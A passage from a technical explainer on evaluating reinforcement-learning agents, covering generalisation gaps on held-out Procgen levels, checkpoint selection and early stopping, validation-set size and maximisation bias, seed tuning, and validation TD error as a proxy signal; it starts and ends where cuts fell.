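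In the study, Heist agents trained for 25 million steps had a higher training return, 6.94, but their held-out return was still no better than random play. These longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16 and made far fewer updates, each based on more experience, so comparing them with the shorter runs does not isolate the effect of longer training.

Cobbe and colleagues used a harder standard than random play, the score of an agent trained without seeing the screen. At the easy setting, which the floor study also used, this blind agent scores 5 in CoinRun. The 5.72 in the table is well above the random floor of 3.28 but only slightly above the blind agent's score. In Dodgeball, the blind agent scores 1.5, more than the 1.09 that agents that could see the screen scored on new levels. An agent that beats the random floor has learned something useful for new levels,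 but that may be only which buttons are generally worth pressing.

### Sampled or most probable actions

The score can depend heavily on how the agent turns probabilities into actions, as the last column of the larger table shows. In Miner, the same networks on the same new levels earned 5.93 when they sampled actions and 0.60 when they took the most probable one. Someone who saw only the second score would conclude that the agents did worse than random play, which earned 1.17.

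The likely reason, as in the three-doors example, is that an uncertain agent can get stuck if it never varies its choice. If it slightly prefers "left" in a corridor where left is blocked, it will walk into the wall until time runs out, whereas an agent that samples its actions will soon try another direction.

Procgen's controls might also explain the poor result. Many of the 15 actions have the same effect, and in Miner three of them move the player left. If each of those three has a probability of 15% and "up" has 20%, an agent that picks the most probable action will go up, even though its total probability of going left is 45%. The study tested this explanation by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing. The Miner agents then scored 0.47, so split probabilities probably do not explain the poor result. The check was imperfect because some actions are equivalent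 only in certain situations.

Sampling does not always give the higher score. In FruitBot, always taking the most probable action scored higher than sampling in all six runs, and in StarPilot the difference was within the noise. So no single correction can convert scores from one method into scores from the other.

Sampling actions is the natural way to test PPO, because PPO trains the sampled policy. For DQN, the natural test is to always take the action with the highest predicted return. The difference between the two tests should shrink as an agent becomes more certain. The Procgen agents trained for less than a third of the 25 million steps that Cobbe and colleagues recommend at the easy setting, so the Miner result may exaggerate the problem for fully trained agents.

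### A running average or a fixed checkpoint

Researchers often don't make these choices explicitly. The same study examined the code of twelve Procgen projects published between 2019 and 2025, eleven of which tested agents on held-out levels. All eleven sampled actions for their policy-gradient agents, but in nine the test code inherited this setting from a default or from the training code.

Six of the projects reported a running average of recent test episodes, collected while training continued. The network changes during that time, so the average does not measure any one checkpoint. If held-out return falls steadily from 6.0 to 5.0 over those episodes, the reported score is about 5.5, although the final agent scores 5.0. If held-out return is rising, the average understates the final agent's score.

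The six projects calculated their training scores in the same way, so their gaps are at least comparable. The study did not measure how much the averages differed from the scores of fixed checkpoints, and it does not claim that any published result is wrong.

Running averages are also the right measure for some purposes. Machado and colleagues recommended reporting the average score over the last 100 training episodes in Atari, because they wanted to reward agents that perform well while they learn. But someone who plans to use one saved version of an agent needs that version's score.

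### What a reported gap should state

To make a generalisation gap interpretable, researchers should report:

- the training and held-out returns, as well as the difference between them;
- which checkpoint they tested, and whether it could continue learning during the test;
- whether the agent sampled its actions or took the most probable one, with the same rule on both sets of levels;
- how many levels each set contained, how many episodes the agent played, and which random seeds selected the levels, since another selection can give a different result;
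- the random floor on both sets, measured with the same procedure;
- which statistical test they used, whether they chose it before seeing the results, and how they corrected for testing several games.

Without the correction, eight independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 34% chance of producing at least one false positive. Measuring the random floor takes minutes and needs no training.

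## How are held-out environments used to choose a checkpoint or stop training?

A training run produces many versions of an agent. Researchers can use the return on validation environments to help choose which version to keep and to decide whether to stop the run early.

### The procedure

The steps below assume levels that a generator builds from seeds, but the same steps work for code repositories or mathematics problems.

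1. Divide the seeds at random into training, validation and test sets.
2. Build the levels and compare them. Remove any validation level that also appears in training, and any test level that appears in either of the other sets.
3. Fix the evaluation rule: which validation levels the agent plays, how many episodes, the time limit, and whether it samples its actions or takes the most probable one.
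4. Measure the starting agent's validation return, save that agent as the best checkpoint so far, and set a counter to 0.
5. Train for k steps on the training levels.
6. Switch learning off and measure the mean return on the validation levels. If it beats the best so far, save the agent as the new best checkpoint and reset the counter to 0. Otherwise, add 1 to the counter.
7. Stop if the counter exceeds the patience or the training budget runs out. Otherwise, go back to step 5.
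8. Play the test levels once with the best checkpoint and report the return.

To select a checkpoint after a full run, leave out the patience and let the budget alone end the training.

The action rule in step 3 has to stay the same throughout the run. In Miner, for example, switching rules halfway through would look like a sudden collapse or recovery in performance. It also helps to evaluate every checkpoint on the same validation levels, so that none scores higher just because its levels were easier.

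The "once" in step 8 also matters, because choosing another checkpoint after a disappointing test would turn the test levels into validation levels.

### Different seeds can produce the same level

Step 2 is still needed when the three sets use different seeds, although it is then easy to skip. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *RLiD* that different seeds were not enough. They trained language models to pick actions from a menu without writing out any reasoning. One task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

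In the version with images, 65,535 training seeds produced only 21,495 distinct boards. The researchers reserved 256 of the seeds for validation. These gave 249 distinct boards, but 205 of them also came up among the remaining training seeds. In the benchmark they used for comparison with other methods, 107 of the 128 puzzles also matched a training board. An agent that had memorised its training boards could therefore do well on both sets.

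For a cleaner test, Chen and colleagues built a sealed set of 1,024 puzzles, discarding any candidate whose starting position matched a training, validation or benchmark puzzle. They rejected 4,828 of 5,881 candidates for matching a training puzzle. Agents trained in three ways all scored 4.7 to 7.9 percentage points lower on the sealed set than on the benchmark.

Memorisation may explain part of that drop. But the filter also left mostly boards that the generator rarely produces, and these may be harder. The sealed set still includes 728 puzzles that are rotated or mirrored copies of training boards. Removing exact matches prevents an agent from replaying a memorised solution move for move, but a claim that the agent can solve new kinds of puzzle would need a stricter filter.

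### Choosing after the run or stopping during it

Early stopping can choose a different checkpoint from the one chosen after a full run, even when both use the same validation curve. In the invented run below, the budget is 100 million steps, the agent plays the validation levels every 10 million steps, and the patience is 2.

| Training steps (millions) | Validation return | Best so far | Measurements without improvement |
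|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0 |
| 20 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 |
| 30 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0 |
| 40 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 1 |
| 50 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 2 |
| 60 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 3 |
| 70 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 0 |
| 80 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 0 |
| 90 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 1 |
| 100 | 5.7 | 6.2 | 2 |

Early stopping ends the run at 60 million steps, when the counter reaches 3 and exceeds the patience, so the training in the last four rows is not run. It keeps the checkpoint from 30 million steps, which has a validation return of 5.4. Selection after the full run keeps the checkpoint from 80 million steps, which has a validation return of 6.2. Early stopping therefore uses 40 million fewer training steps, but the checkpoint it keeps has a validation return 0.8 points lower.

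With a patience of 3, the run would have continued past the dip, and both methods would have chosen the checkpoint from 80 million steps. The effect of patience also depends on the interval between measurements. A patience of 2 ends a run 30 million steps after its last improvement if measurements are 10 million steps apart, but after only 15 million if they are 5 million apart.

Both methods require saving the best checkpoint during training. When early stopping ends the run, the agent already performs worse than it did at its peak, with a return of 5.1 in this example. The final agent of the full run has a return of 5.7, also well below the peak.

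#### A run that stopped in good time

In *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Composition of Quantum Circuit Optimisation Passes*, Mills, Williams and colleagues (2026) used early stopping for an agent that simplifies quantum circuits. A quantum circuit is a sequence of operations, called gates, on quantum bits (qubits). Two-qubit gates, which act on two qubits, are often the main source of errors. The agent applies existing simplification routines one after another. Its reward for each routine is the fraction of the original two-qubit gates that the routine removes, minus a small penalty during training.

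The researchers generated 402,558 circuits, held back 10% of them for validation, and tested the agents on another 40,412. They stopped training when the mean validation return had not improved for more than five measurements, or at 300,000 transitions, where each transition applies one routine. All nine runs levelled off before the limit, typically stopping at around 150,000 transitions.

A separate timed run stopped after 135,168 transitions and 2.98 hours. At that speed, the full budget would have taken about 6.6 hours. Running the simplification routines took nearly 80% of the time, so cutting the number of transitions was an effective way to save time.

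Early stopping probably did little to prevent overfitting here. About 362,000 circuits remained for training, more than the number of transitions in even the longest possible run. The agent therefore saw most circuits at most once and had little chance to memorise them.

#### A run that stopped too soon

In O'Keeffe (2026), *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving*, an agent solves equations one algebraic step at a time. Some equations need a change of variables, as in completing the square. One of five training runs stopped early, at 1.95 million of its planned 3 million steps, before the agent had fully learned to solve them. That run's agent solved 47% of the test equations, while the other four runs averaged about 87%. These scores come from a search that keeps the five most promising partial solutions at each step.

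More training might have improved that run, but in a longer experiment of 5 million steps, three of eight runs never solved more than 11% of the equations. A flat validation curve looks much the same whether the agent is about to improve or is permanently stuck.

### Where the validation environments come from

Reinforcement learning researchers have used separate validation environments since at least 2021. DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning project (2021) trained agents to play many games in generated 3D worlds, and kept its validation worlds separate from its test worlds. In the ObjectNav task, an agent searches an unfamiliar building for a given kind of object. Ye and colleagues (2021) worked on this task and reported the checkpoint that scored best on the validation scenes.

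Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Where It Matters*, took their validation tasks from the training collection. They trained language-model agents to complete tasks by typing commands in a terminal. Their method, DepGPO, is a variant of GRPO that gives more weight to commands that affect the files the final check inspects.

In one GRPO study, the researchers sampled four attempts at each task and kept only the tasks with both successes and failures, because the others provide no training signal. They sorted the remaining tasks by identifier, used the first 90% for training and kept the rest for validation. This left 54 to 65 validation tasks, depending on the model and the task collection. Each run lasted 150 updates, and they tested the checkpoint with the highest validation success rate. They reserved Terminal-Bench, a separate set of 89 terminal tasks, for the final results.

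Sorting tasks by identifier makes the split easy to reproduce but not random. If those with neighbouring identifiers resemble each other, the validation set may contain too many tasks of one kind.

Validation tasks from the training collection may also fail to predict performance on a different benchmark. In one setting, the selected GRPO checkpoint solved 11.1% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, down from 15.3% before reinforcement learning. The checkpoint may well have been the best on the validation tasks, but Terminal-Bench contains different tasks, and agents could take up to 56 steps on them, compared with 10 in training. The DepGPO agent, which Li and colleagues selected by the same rule, solved 25.2%.

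O'Keeffe instead divided the test set, using 30% of the 91 held-out equations to choose the checkpoint and the other 64 to calculate the reported score. This leaves the training set intact but makes the test set smaller. In the longer experiment, O'Keeffe chose checkpoints in the same way but scored them on all 91 equations, including those used to choose them. When the agents always took the most probable action, they solved 73% of the equations in this experiment and 67% in the main one. Reusing equations may have contributed to the difference, but the 73% also comes from longer runs and excludes the three runs that failed.

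Researchers with a level generator don't have to take validation levels from another set, because they can easily generate more from new seeds. But the usual Procgen protocol has only training and test levels, so researchers who want a validation set have to set aside some of the test levels.

No one seems to have published a count of how many Procgen studies use held-out levels to choose a checkpoint. Many studies train for a fixed number of steps and report the result at the end, so they don't need to choose one. They still have to choose settings such as the learning rate, and if they compare settings on the test levels, they are using those levels as a validation set.

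### Is the selected checkpoint better than the last one?

Selecting a checkpoint can only help if the run contains a better agent than its final one. Chen and colleagues compared the selected checkpoint with the final one in 14 runs, on tasks ranging from science questions to household chores in a text-based game. The two had the same test score in seven runs, in several cases because the final checkpoint was the one selected. The final checkpoint scored higher in six runs and the selected one in only one. The largest difference was 2.3 percentage points, in favour of the final checkpoint.

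Checkpoint selection did help in longer runs on the text version of Sokoban. After 1,000 training iterations, it raised the average test success of one model from 77.2% to 81.8%, and that of a smaller model from 74.9% to 78.6%, with three runs each. It also roughly halved the variation between runs. Presumably some runs ended at a low point, which selection avoided.

Chen and colleagues used final checkpoints for most of their main results. They had recorded test scores during training to plot learning curves, so those scores could have influenced decisions during development. Always reporting the final checkpoint at least prevents anyone from picking the best point on the test curve.

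Checkpoint selection can also change the outcome of a comparison between two training methods. If selection picks an early checkpoint, an agent that peaks early and then collapses may look as good as one that stays at its peak. In the terminal experiments, one GRPO run lost much of its improvement, and its gradient was exactly zero in 43 of the last 45 updates. Li and colleagues applied the same selection rule to every method, so the GRPO agent's score could come from before the decline. They examined stability separately, using the full training curves.

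O'Keeffe removed both checkpoint selection and early stopping when testing which parts of the equation solver mattered. Every version trained for 3 million steps, so none could score better by being "frozen at a luckier step", which makes the comparison of training methods cleaner. Someone who plans to deploy an agent would still want the best checkpoint, so it makes sense for them to compare each method together with its selection rule.

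### Choosing a training recipe

Validation environments can also help to choose how the agent trains. In the image version of Sokoban, Chen and colleagues used the 256 reserved puzzles to choose among four ways of training an agent for another 200 iterations after its first 180. The first was ordinary training, the second added replay of the agent's earlier successes, the third used a curriculum that favoured puzzles the agent solved only some of the time, and the fourth combined replay with the curriculum. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that the final checkpoints solved.

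| Recipe | 256 validation puzzles | 128 benchmark puzzles | 1,024 sealed puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.0 | 89.8 | 83.4 |
| Replay | 89.8 | 91.9 | 84.0 |
| Curriculum | 92.6 | 90.6 | 85.3 |
| Replay and curriculum | 92.2 | 92.7 | 84.4 |

The curriculum did best on both the validation puzzles and the sealed puzzles. The combination did best on the benchmark, but using the benchmark to choose a recipe would have made it unreliable as a test. Each recipe was trained only once and the differences are small, so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

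The researchers had chosen the curriculum partly because of its first training run, so they repeated the recipe with two new runs. These averaged 91.3% on the benchmark, slightly above the first run, so the original result was not a fluke.

### When validation return becomes a training signal

Usaratniwart and colleagues' Generalization via Evolutionary Reward Shaping (GERS) uses validation return to change the reward the agent trains on. The method is meant for developers who can train freely in a few environments but receive only a score from others. Their example is an agent that looks for security weaknesses in computer networks. The developer can record every state and action in a practice network, but a client may be willing to return only an overall score from a copy of its own network. A score alone is not enough to compute a policy-gradient update.

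Let ν be the parameters of a shaped reward, which replaces the original reward during training, and let θ be the parameters of the policy network. GERS tries to solve two problems, one inside the other:

$$\max_{\nu}\; J_{\text{val}}\big(\pi_{\theta^*(\nu)}\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(\nu) = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \hat{J}_{\text{train}}(\pi_\theta;\nu)$$

Ĵ_train is the mean discounted return on the training environments under the shaped reward, and J_val is the mean return on the validation environments under the original reward. The inner problem is to train the best possible agent for a given shaped reward. The outer problem is to find the shaped reward whose agent performs best on the validation environments.

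Solving the inner problem from scratch for every candidate reward would take too long, so GERS works in rounds:

1. Train an agent with PPO on the original reward.
2. Draw several candidate shaped rewards with CMA-ES, an evolutionary search method that samples parameter settings and gradually shifts towards those that score well.
3. Train a copy of the current agent on each candidate reward, using only the training environments.
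4. Measure each copy's original return in the validation environments.
5. Update CMA-ES with these scores, and start the next round at step 2 with the best copy.

Keeping the best copy resembles checkpoint selection, but here training continues from the chosen agent, and the validation scores also determine which rewards it trains on next. The validation environments therefore affect the network's parameters, even though no gradients are computed on them, so they are no longer held out and the agent can overfit to them.

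The agent can absorb far more information about the validation environments this way than through the choice of a checkpoint. In a rough calculation with invented numbers, choosing one of 20 checkpoints passes on at most log₂ 20, or 4.3, bits. CMA-ES uses the ranking of its candidates, and ten candidates have 10! possible rankings, so each round can pass on up to 21.8 bits, and 20 rounds up to 436. That is about a hundred times as much information, which makes Bertran and colleagues' limit on the expected gap about ten times as large. These are upper limits, and the actual overfitting may be much smaller. Having many validation environments also lowers the limit, and GERS assumes that there are far more of them than training environments.

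Evaluating a GERS agent therefore requires a further set of environments that the search did not use. Usaratniwart and colleagues tested agents on such a set in simulated control tasks with altered physics. GERS did better than plain PPO and about as well as domain randomisation, which here meant training directly on the training and validation environments together. A developer with full access to the validation environments could add them to the training set, while one who receives only scores can use GERS to get a similar benefit.

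## How large must a validation set be for its choice to be trusted?

The closer the checkpoints are in performance, the larger the validation set must be. A validation score is an average over a limited sample of levels and episodes, so it differs from the agent's true mean return partly by chance. A hundred levels are usually enough to detect a drop of 20 percentage points, but picking out a checkpoint that is 5 points better than the rest can take about a thousand.

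### Levels and episodes

Suppose an agent plays N validation levels, with m episodes on each. We can write its return in episode j on level i as

$$R_{ij} = \mu + a_i + e_{ij}$$

Here μ is the agent's true mean return over all levels the generator can produce. The term a_i is how much easier or harder than average level i is for this agent, and e_ij is the luck of one episode, for example from sampled actions. The validation score averages N independent values of a and Nm independent values of e, so its variance is

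$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{levels}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{episodes}}}{Nm}$$

The square root of this variance is the standard error, and about 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of μ. More episodes on the same levels shrink only the second term of the variance. If the sample happens to contain too many easy levels, replaying them a thousand times gives a precise score that is still too high.

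Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same formula for language models answering test questions. In one example, the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, which makes the variance 1/12 between questions and 1/6 within them. The table uses these variances for levels.

| Levels | Episodes per level | Total episodes | Standard error (percentage points) |
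|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.9 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 |

When a generator can produce new levels, the best use of a fixed number of episodes is therefore to play each level once. Repeating levels makes more sense when they are scarce, as with code repositories that someone has to prepare by hand.

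Making the agent always take its most probable action removes the variation from luck within each level, but it can increase the differences between levels. Miller gives the example of a model answering true-or-false questions, again with chances of success spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the model always gives its most probable answer, it gets each question always right or always wrong, and the variance between questions triples to 1/4. With 100 questions, the standard error is still 5.0 points, and repeating the questions can no longer reduce it.

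The formula also assumes that the levels are independent. Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Similarly, a validation set of 60 bugs from six code repositories may give little more information than six independent tasks.

### Comparing checkpoints on the same levels

To choose a checkpoint, we only need to know which one is better. If two checkpoints play the same levels, an unusually easy sample raises both scores and largely cancels out of the difference. For checkpoints A and B, the variance of the difference is

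$$\text{Var}(\bar R_A - \bar R_B) = \text{Var}(\bar R_A) + \text{Var}(\bar R_B) - \frac{2\,\text{Cov}(a_A, a_B)}{N}$$

The covariance is large when both checkpoints find the same levels hard, which is likely for two versions of one agent.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared two training runs from the same checkpoint, task by task, on the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The error from the choice of tasks was only about a sixth of the error from randomness in the models' answers, so repeating each task helps in this case. Averaging 36 attempts per task would cut the comparison's total error to about a quarter of what it is with one attempt.

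Wang also averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints, which needs no extra attempts. The difference between the two runs rose from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors, above the usual significance threshold of about 2. Averaging helps compare two runs, or an early stretch of training with a late one, but it does not show which of the five checkpoints is best.

Using the same levels throughout also makes the validation curve smoother, which can make it look more accurate than it is. Wang points out that a training curve doesn't show the error from the choice of questions, because every point uses the same ones. The whole curve can be several points too high without looking noisy.

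With many checkpoints, one can first test whether they differ at all. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) does this for language models using repeated-measures analysis of variance, which is equivalent to the ordinary paired test when there are only two models. If the test finds no difference among 20 checkpoints, the top one may have scored highest by chance.

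### Why the best score is too high

Suppose a run has 20 checkpoints, all with a true success rate of 60%, and each plays 100 levels once. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 4.9 \text{ percentage points}$$

If the errors are independent, the highest of 20 scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The best checkpoint should therefore score about 69%, although it is no better than the others. With 1,000 levels, the standard error falls to 1.5 points and the expected best score falls to about 63%.

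| Checkpoints compared | Expected best score, 100 levels | Expected best score, 1,000 levels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | 62% |
| 20 | 69% | 63% |
| 100 | 72% | 64% |

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, discuss this problem, called maximisation bias, for the choice of training settings. In terms of checkpoints, it says that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_k \bar R_k\Big] \ge \max_k \mathbb{E}\big[\bar R_k\big]$$

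where R̄_k is the validation score of checkpoint k. The left side is the expected score of the apparent winner, and the right side is the true mean return of the best checkpoint.

The errors are not independent if all the checkpoints play the same 100 levels. If a third of the variance comes from differences in difficulty between levels, which are the same for every checkpoint, that part of the error moves all 20 scores up or down together and does not change their ranking. The remaining error is then about 4.0 points, and the expected best score falls from 69% to about 67.5%. If all 20 checkpoints succeed on exactly the same levels, they tie and there is no selection effect, but their shared score can still be wrong because the levels may be unusually easy or hard.

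Choosing a checkpoint by luck does harm only when some checkpoints are better than others. If one has a true success rate of 65% and the other nineteen have 60%, and their errors are independent, the better one scores highest on 100 levels only about a quarter of the time. On 1,000 levels, it scores highest nearly nine times in ten.

#### A choice made on 36 questions

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a language-model agent that answers questions by searching a text collection. Verma first compared its checkpoints on about 36 questions from each of several datasets. One checkpoint scored 66.7% on the TriviaQA dataset, but 55.6% when Verma tested it on 500 questions. On another dataset, its score fell from 41.7% to 35.0%.

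Drops of this size are unsurprising, because the 95% margin of error with 36 questions is about 16 points. With 500 questions it is 4.4 points, and Verma considers that many questions enough to choose a checkpoint and to detect a 5-point difference. But 4.4 points is the margin for a single score. The margin for the difference between two independent scores is about 6.2 points, so 500 questions would not reliably reveal a 5-point difference unless the comparison is paired.

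A larger set does not correct for changes in the test procedure either. When Verma retested the same checkpoint on 500 questions per dataset, its average fell from 30.8% to 23.1%. The cause is unresolved, but possible explanations include different questions, a different description of the search tool and different rules for extracting the answer. In both tests, however, this version of the agent did better than the others in its family.

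#### Why the winner needs a fresh test

Levels that were not used to choose the checkpoint give an unbiased estimate of its return. In the example with 20 equal checkpoints, the winner would score 60% on average on a fresh test set, whatever it scored in validation. The test set also needs enough levels, because the same variance formula applies to it.

Patterson and colleagues describe a similar two-stage procedure for choosing training settings. Researchers try many settings, pick the one that scores best, and then train with it again on new random seeds to get the score they report. This measures the chosen setting fairly, but it does not show whether the choice was right, because a hundred new runs can give a very precise score for what is actually the second-best setting.

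Patterson and colleagues suggest assessing a selection by resampling the original results many times and repeating the selection each time. One can assess the choice of checkpoint in the same way by resampling the validation levels. If three different checkpoints each win about a third of the time, the validation set is too small to separate them. It then makes sense to replay those three on a larger set of new levels.

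### How much patience does a noisy score need?

A lucky score can also end training too early, because later checkpoints have to beat it. Suppose a checkpoint with a true success rate of 60% scores 69% on 100 levels, and the next three checkpoints have true success rates of 61%, 62% and 63%. With a patience of 2, training stops after three measurements without a new best score. If the checkpoints' measurement errors are independent, there is about an 80% chance that none of the three beats 69% and training stops while the agent is still improving.

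With 1,000 levels, an equally lucky score would be about 63%, and the chance of stopping falls to about 30%. With the original 100 levels and a patience of 10, the chance falls to about 2%. But if the agent really has stopped improving, that patience requires at least 11 more rounds of training, or at least 110 million steps with no benefit if each round takes 10 million. A larger validation set therefore often takes less compute overall when playing the levels takes much less than training.

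#### The advice to wait 50 to 100 steps

Another reason for patience is that, in Verma's own runs, reward trails a language model's real learning by roughly 50 to 100 training steps, so a stopping rule should tolerate a flat stretch at least that long. Verma cautions that this range is not universal and advises readers to measure the lag in their own system.

The evidence for the specific range is thin. The book's example of the lag is a 30-billion-parameter model whose validation accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 1.2% at the start to 5.0% at step 10 and 29.7% at step 20. Stopping in the first few steps would have been a mistake, but the run does not show a lag of 50 steps. The book also reports that a search agent's behaviour became erratic about 15 steps before its reward fell, and that warning signs generally appear 30 to 100 steps ahead.

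It is also unclear how to observe "real learning" before it affects any score. Verma provides code that shifts the training-reward curve against the held-out curve to find the shift where they match best. This measures how far training reward trails held-out performance, so it does not show that held-out performance itself is late. The method can also be unreliable when both curves rise steadily, because such curves match well at almost any shift.

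In another of Verma's runs, a model training on school mathematics reached 94.62% accuracy at steps 100 and 150, 94.54% at step 200 and 94.85% at step 250. These differences are smaller than the standard error, which is about 0.6 points with 1,319 test questions. Verma concludes that the run should have stopped earlier. Continuing from step 100 to step 200 doubled its length without a measurable gain.

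The safest part of the advice is to measure how long an agent's performance stays flat before improving again, and to set the patience accordingly. The number of steps does not carry over from one system to another.

### Using the same validation set many times

Researchers rarely use a validation set for just one decision. If they try ten learning rates and save 20 checkpoints from each run, they are choosing among 200 candidates. If every candidate has a true success rate of 60% and the candidates' errors on 100 validation levels are independent, the best score should be about 73%.

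This can also make a new method look better than an old one. If researchers compare 200 candidates for their method and only 20 for the older one, the expected best scores are 73% and 69% even if the methods are equally good. Patterson and colleagues recommend trying the same number of settings for each method. This makes the comparison fairer, but both scores are still too high, so a final test on new levels is necessary.

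The bias also builds up over a project. A researcher who keeps each change to the reward that improves the validation scores gradually fits the method to those levels. With a generator, one can draw new validation levels for each major decision, as long as all the remaining candidates play them.

### Tuning on the seeds that are later reported

The same problem arises with the random seeds of training runs, which are different from the seeds that generate levels. A training seed determines, for example, the network's starting parameters and which actions the agent happens to try, so two runs with the same settings can end very differently.

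In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) tuned settings such as the learning rate on a few training seeds, then tested the best ones on other seeds. The table shows results for PPO on the arm-swinging task Acrobot. Scores are average penalties, so lower is better, and an agent that never succeeds gets 500. Random search tries settings at random. DEHB is an evolutionary search that tests many settings in short runs and continues the promising ones.

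| Tuning seeds | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 341 | 78 | 137 |
| 3 | 76 | 381 | 88 | 99 |
| 5 | 79 | 465 | 89 | 117 |
| 10 | 156 | 465 | 108 | 100 |

With up to five tuning seeds, DEHB found better settings than random search, but those settings did far worse on new seeds. More tuning seeds helped random search at first but did not help DEHB. Eimer and colleagues suggest that requiring settings to work on many seeds makes the search harder. The results varied widely between repetitions, and the gap was much smaller in some other cases. On Pendulum, another control task, DEHB's penalty with one tuning seed rose only from 112 to 151.

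Eimer and colleagues also saw large gaps between performance on tuning seeds and on new seeds in Procgen. In BigFish, settings from one search method did about five times worse on new seeds. They therefore recommend separate seeds for tuning and testing, and separate sets of environments when the goal is to generalise. Comparing a new method's results on its tuning seeds with an older method's results on new seeds would be unfair to the older method.

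More validation levels do not solve this problem, because they only measure one trained agent more precisely. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) separates the variance between training runs from the variance between test episodes in simulated control tasks. With ten runs and ten episodes per run, testing on more episodes brought only minor gains. Verma estimates that if scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 5-point improvement with 80% probability takes about 16 runs of each method, and detecting a 2-point improvement takes nearly 100.

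### Can cross-validation make up for a small set?

When data are scarce, practitioners of supervised learning often use cross-validation. They divide the examples into, say, five parts, train on four and validate on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used once for validation. They then pick the settings with the best average score and train a final model on all the examples.

Patterson and colleagues argue that this does not carry over directly to online reinforcement learning, where an agent keeps learning after deployment. The question there is how well the learning algorithm will do in its new environment, counting the mistakes it makes while learning. There is no dataset to split beforehand, and researchers can see how the algorithm performs only once it is deployed.

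This objection is weaker for an agent that trains on a fixed set of levels and then stops learning. If only 100 levels are available, one could divide them into five parts and train five agents, each with a different part held out. But this takes five training runs, and it evaluates the training procedure rather than the final agent's checkpoints. If the five agents peak at very different times, the average of those times is a poor guide to when the final run should stop.

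Patterson and colleagues propose a version for researchers who have several environments and want settings that work in similar ones. They would tune settings on all but one environment, test them on the one left out, and repeat this for each environment. The average test score estimates how well settings tuned on the full collection would do elsewhere. They know of no one who has used the procedure, and warn that it might have unexpected biases. It also needs environments that represent the one where the agent will work, and someone who wants to control a particular physical system seldom has a collection of similar systems to tune on.

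### When deployment differs from validation

A larger validation set gives a more accurate estimate of return on the validation distribution. If the agent will work under other conditions, part of the error does not shrink:

$$\bar R_{\text{val}} - J_{\text{deploy}} = \big(\bar R_{\text{val}} - J_{\text{val}}\big) + \big(J_{\text{val}} - J_{\text{deploy}}\big)$$

J_val and J_deploy are the agent's true mean returns on the two distributions. More validation levels reduce the sampling error in the first bracket but leave the second unchanged.

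For example, suppose checkpoint A solves 80% of ordinary mazes and 30% of mazes with locked doors, while checkpoint B solves 75% and 60%. If all the validation mazes are ordinary, a larger set only makes it more certain that A will be chosen. But if 30% of the mazes in deployment have locked doors, A will solve 65% of all deployment mazes and B will solve 70.5%. B is the better choice whenever more than one in seven deployment mazes has locked doors.

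If the developer knows roughly how common locked doors will be, they can include them in the validation set at that rate, or score the two kinds of maze separately and weight the results. Separate scores are also useful when the rate is unknown, because they show that the choice between A and B depends on it. The code-repair models in *BuggyMLE* had this problem, since each was selected at one difficulty.

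Even with a perfectly matched validation set, a developer can only choose among the checkpoints saved during training. If no version of the agent has learned to open a locked door, the developer has to change the training.

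## Can another signal replace reward on held-out environments?

Running the agent in held-out environments can be too slow or expensive, for example when every episode needs a real robot. It can also be impossible when the developer has only a record of past behaviour. If someone else can run the agent and report a score, a method such as GERS can use that score. Otherwise, the developer needs another number that peaks when return in new environments peaks. Several candidates work in the settings they were designed for, but there is little evidence that any of them tracks return in new environments.

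### Validation TD error

Training repeatedly on stored transitions should get more out of the data, but too many updates often make the agent worse. *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting* links much of the harm to a high TD error on transitions kept out of training:

$$L_{\text{val}} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{val}}|}\sum_{(s,a,r,s') \in D_{\text{val}}} \big(r + \gamma \bar Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)^2$$

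D_val is the set of held-out transitions. Q(s, a) is the return the network predicts after action a in state s, and Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the same network. a′ is an action the current policy would take next. Training minimises the same error on the other transitions.

The researchers trained agents to make a simulated fish swim, using 1, 3, 9 or 20 updates per step. More updates led to lower returns. To find out why, they gave every agent the same recorded experience from a successful agent, so poor exploration could not explain the difference. They then shuffled the recording so that the data no longer changed as the recorded agent improved. Agents with more updates still did worse. Their TD error was mostly lower on the training transitions but higher on held-out ones.

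Validation TD error was also a good guide to the best of the four update rates on the fish task. Selecting the rate this way gave an average rank of 1.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. Selecting by training TD error gave 2.44, barely better than the 2.5 expected from choosing at random. Across seven tasks, the advantage of validation TD error was much smaller, with an average rank of 1.61 against 1.70 for training TD error.

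#### Choosing an agent while it learns

The same study uses this error to choose among regularisation techniques during training. Its method, called AVTD, works as follows:

1. Train several agents on one shared store of transitions, each with a different form of regularisation.
2. At each step, let the agent with the lowest validation TD error choose the action. One time in ten, pick an agent at random instead.
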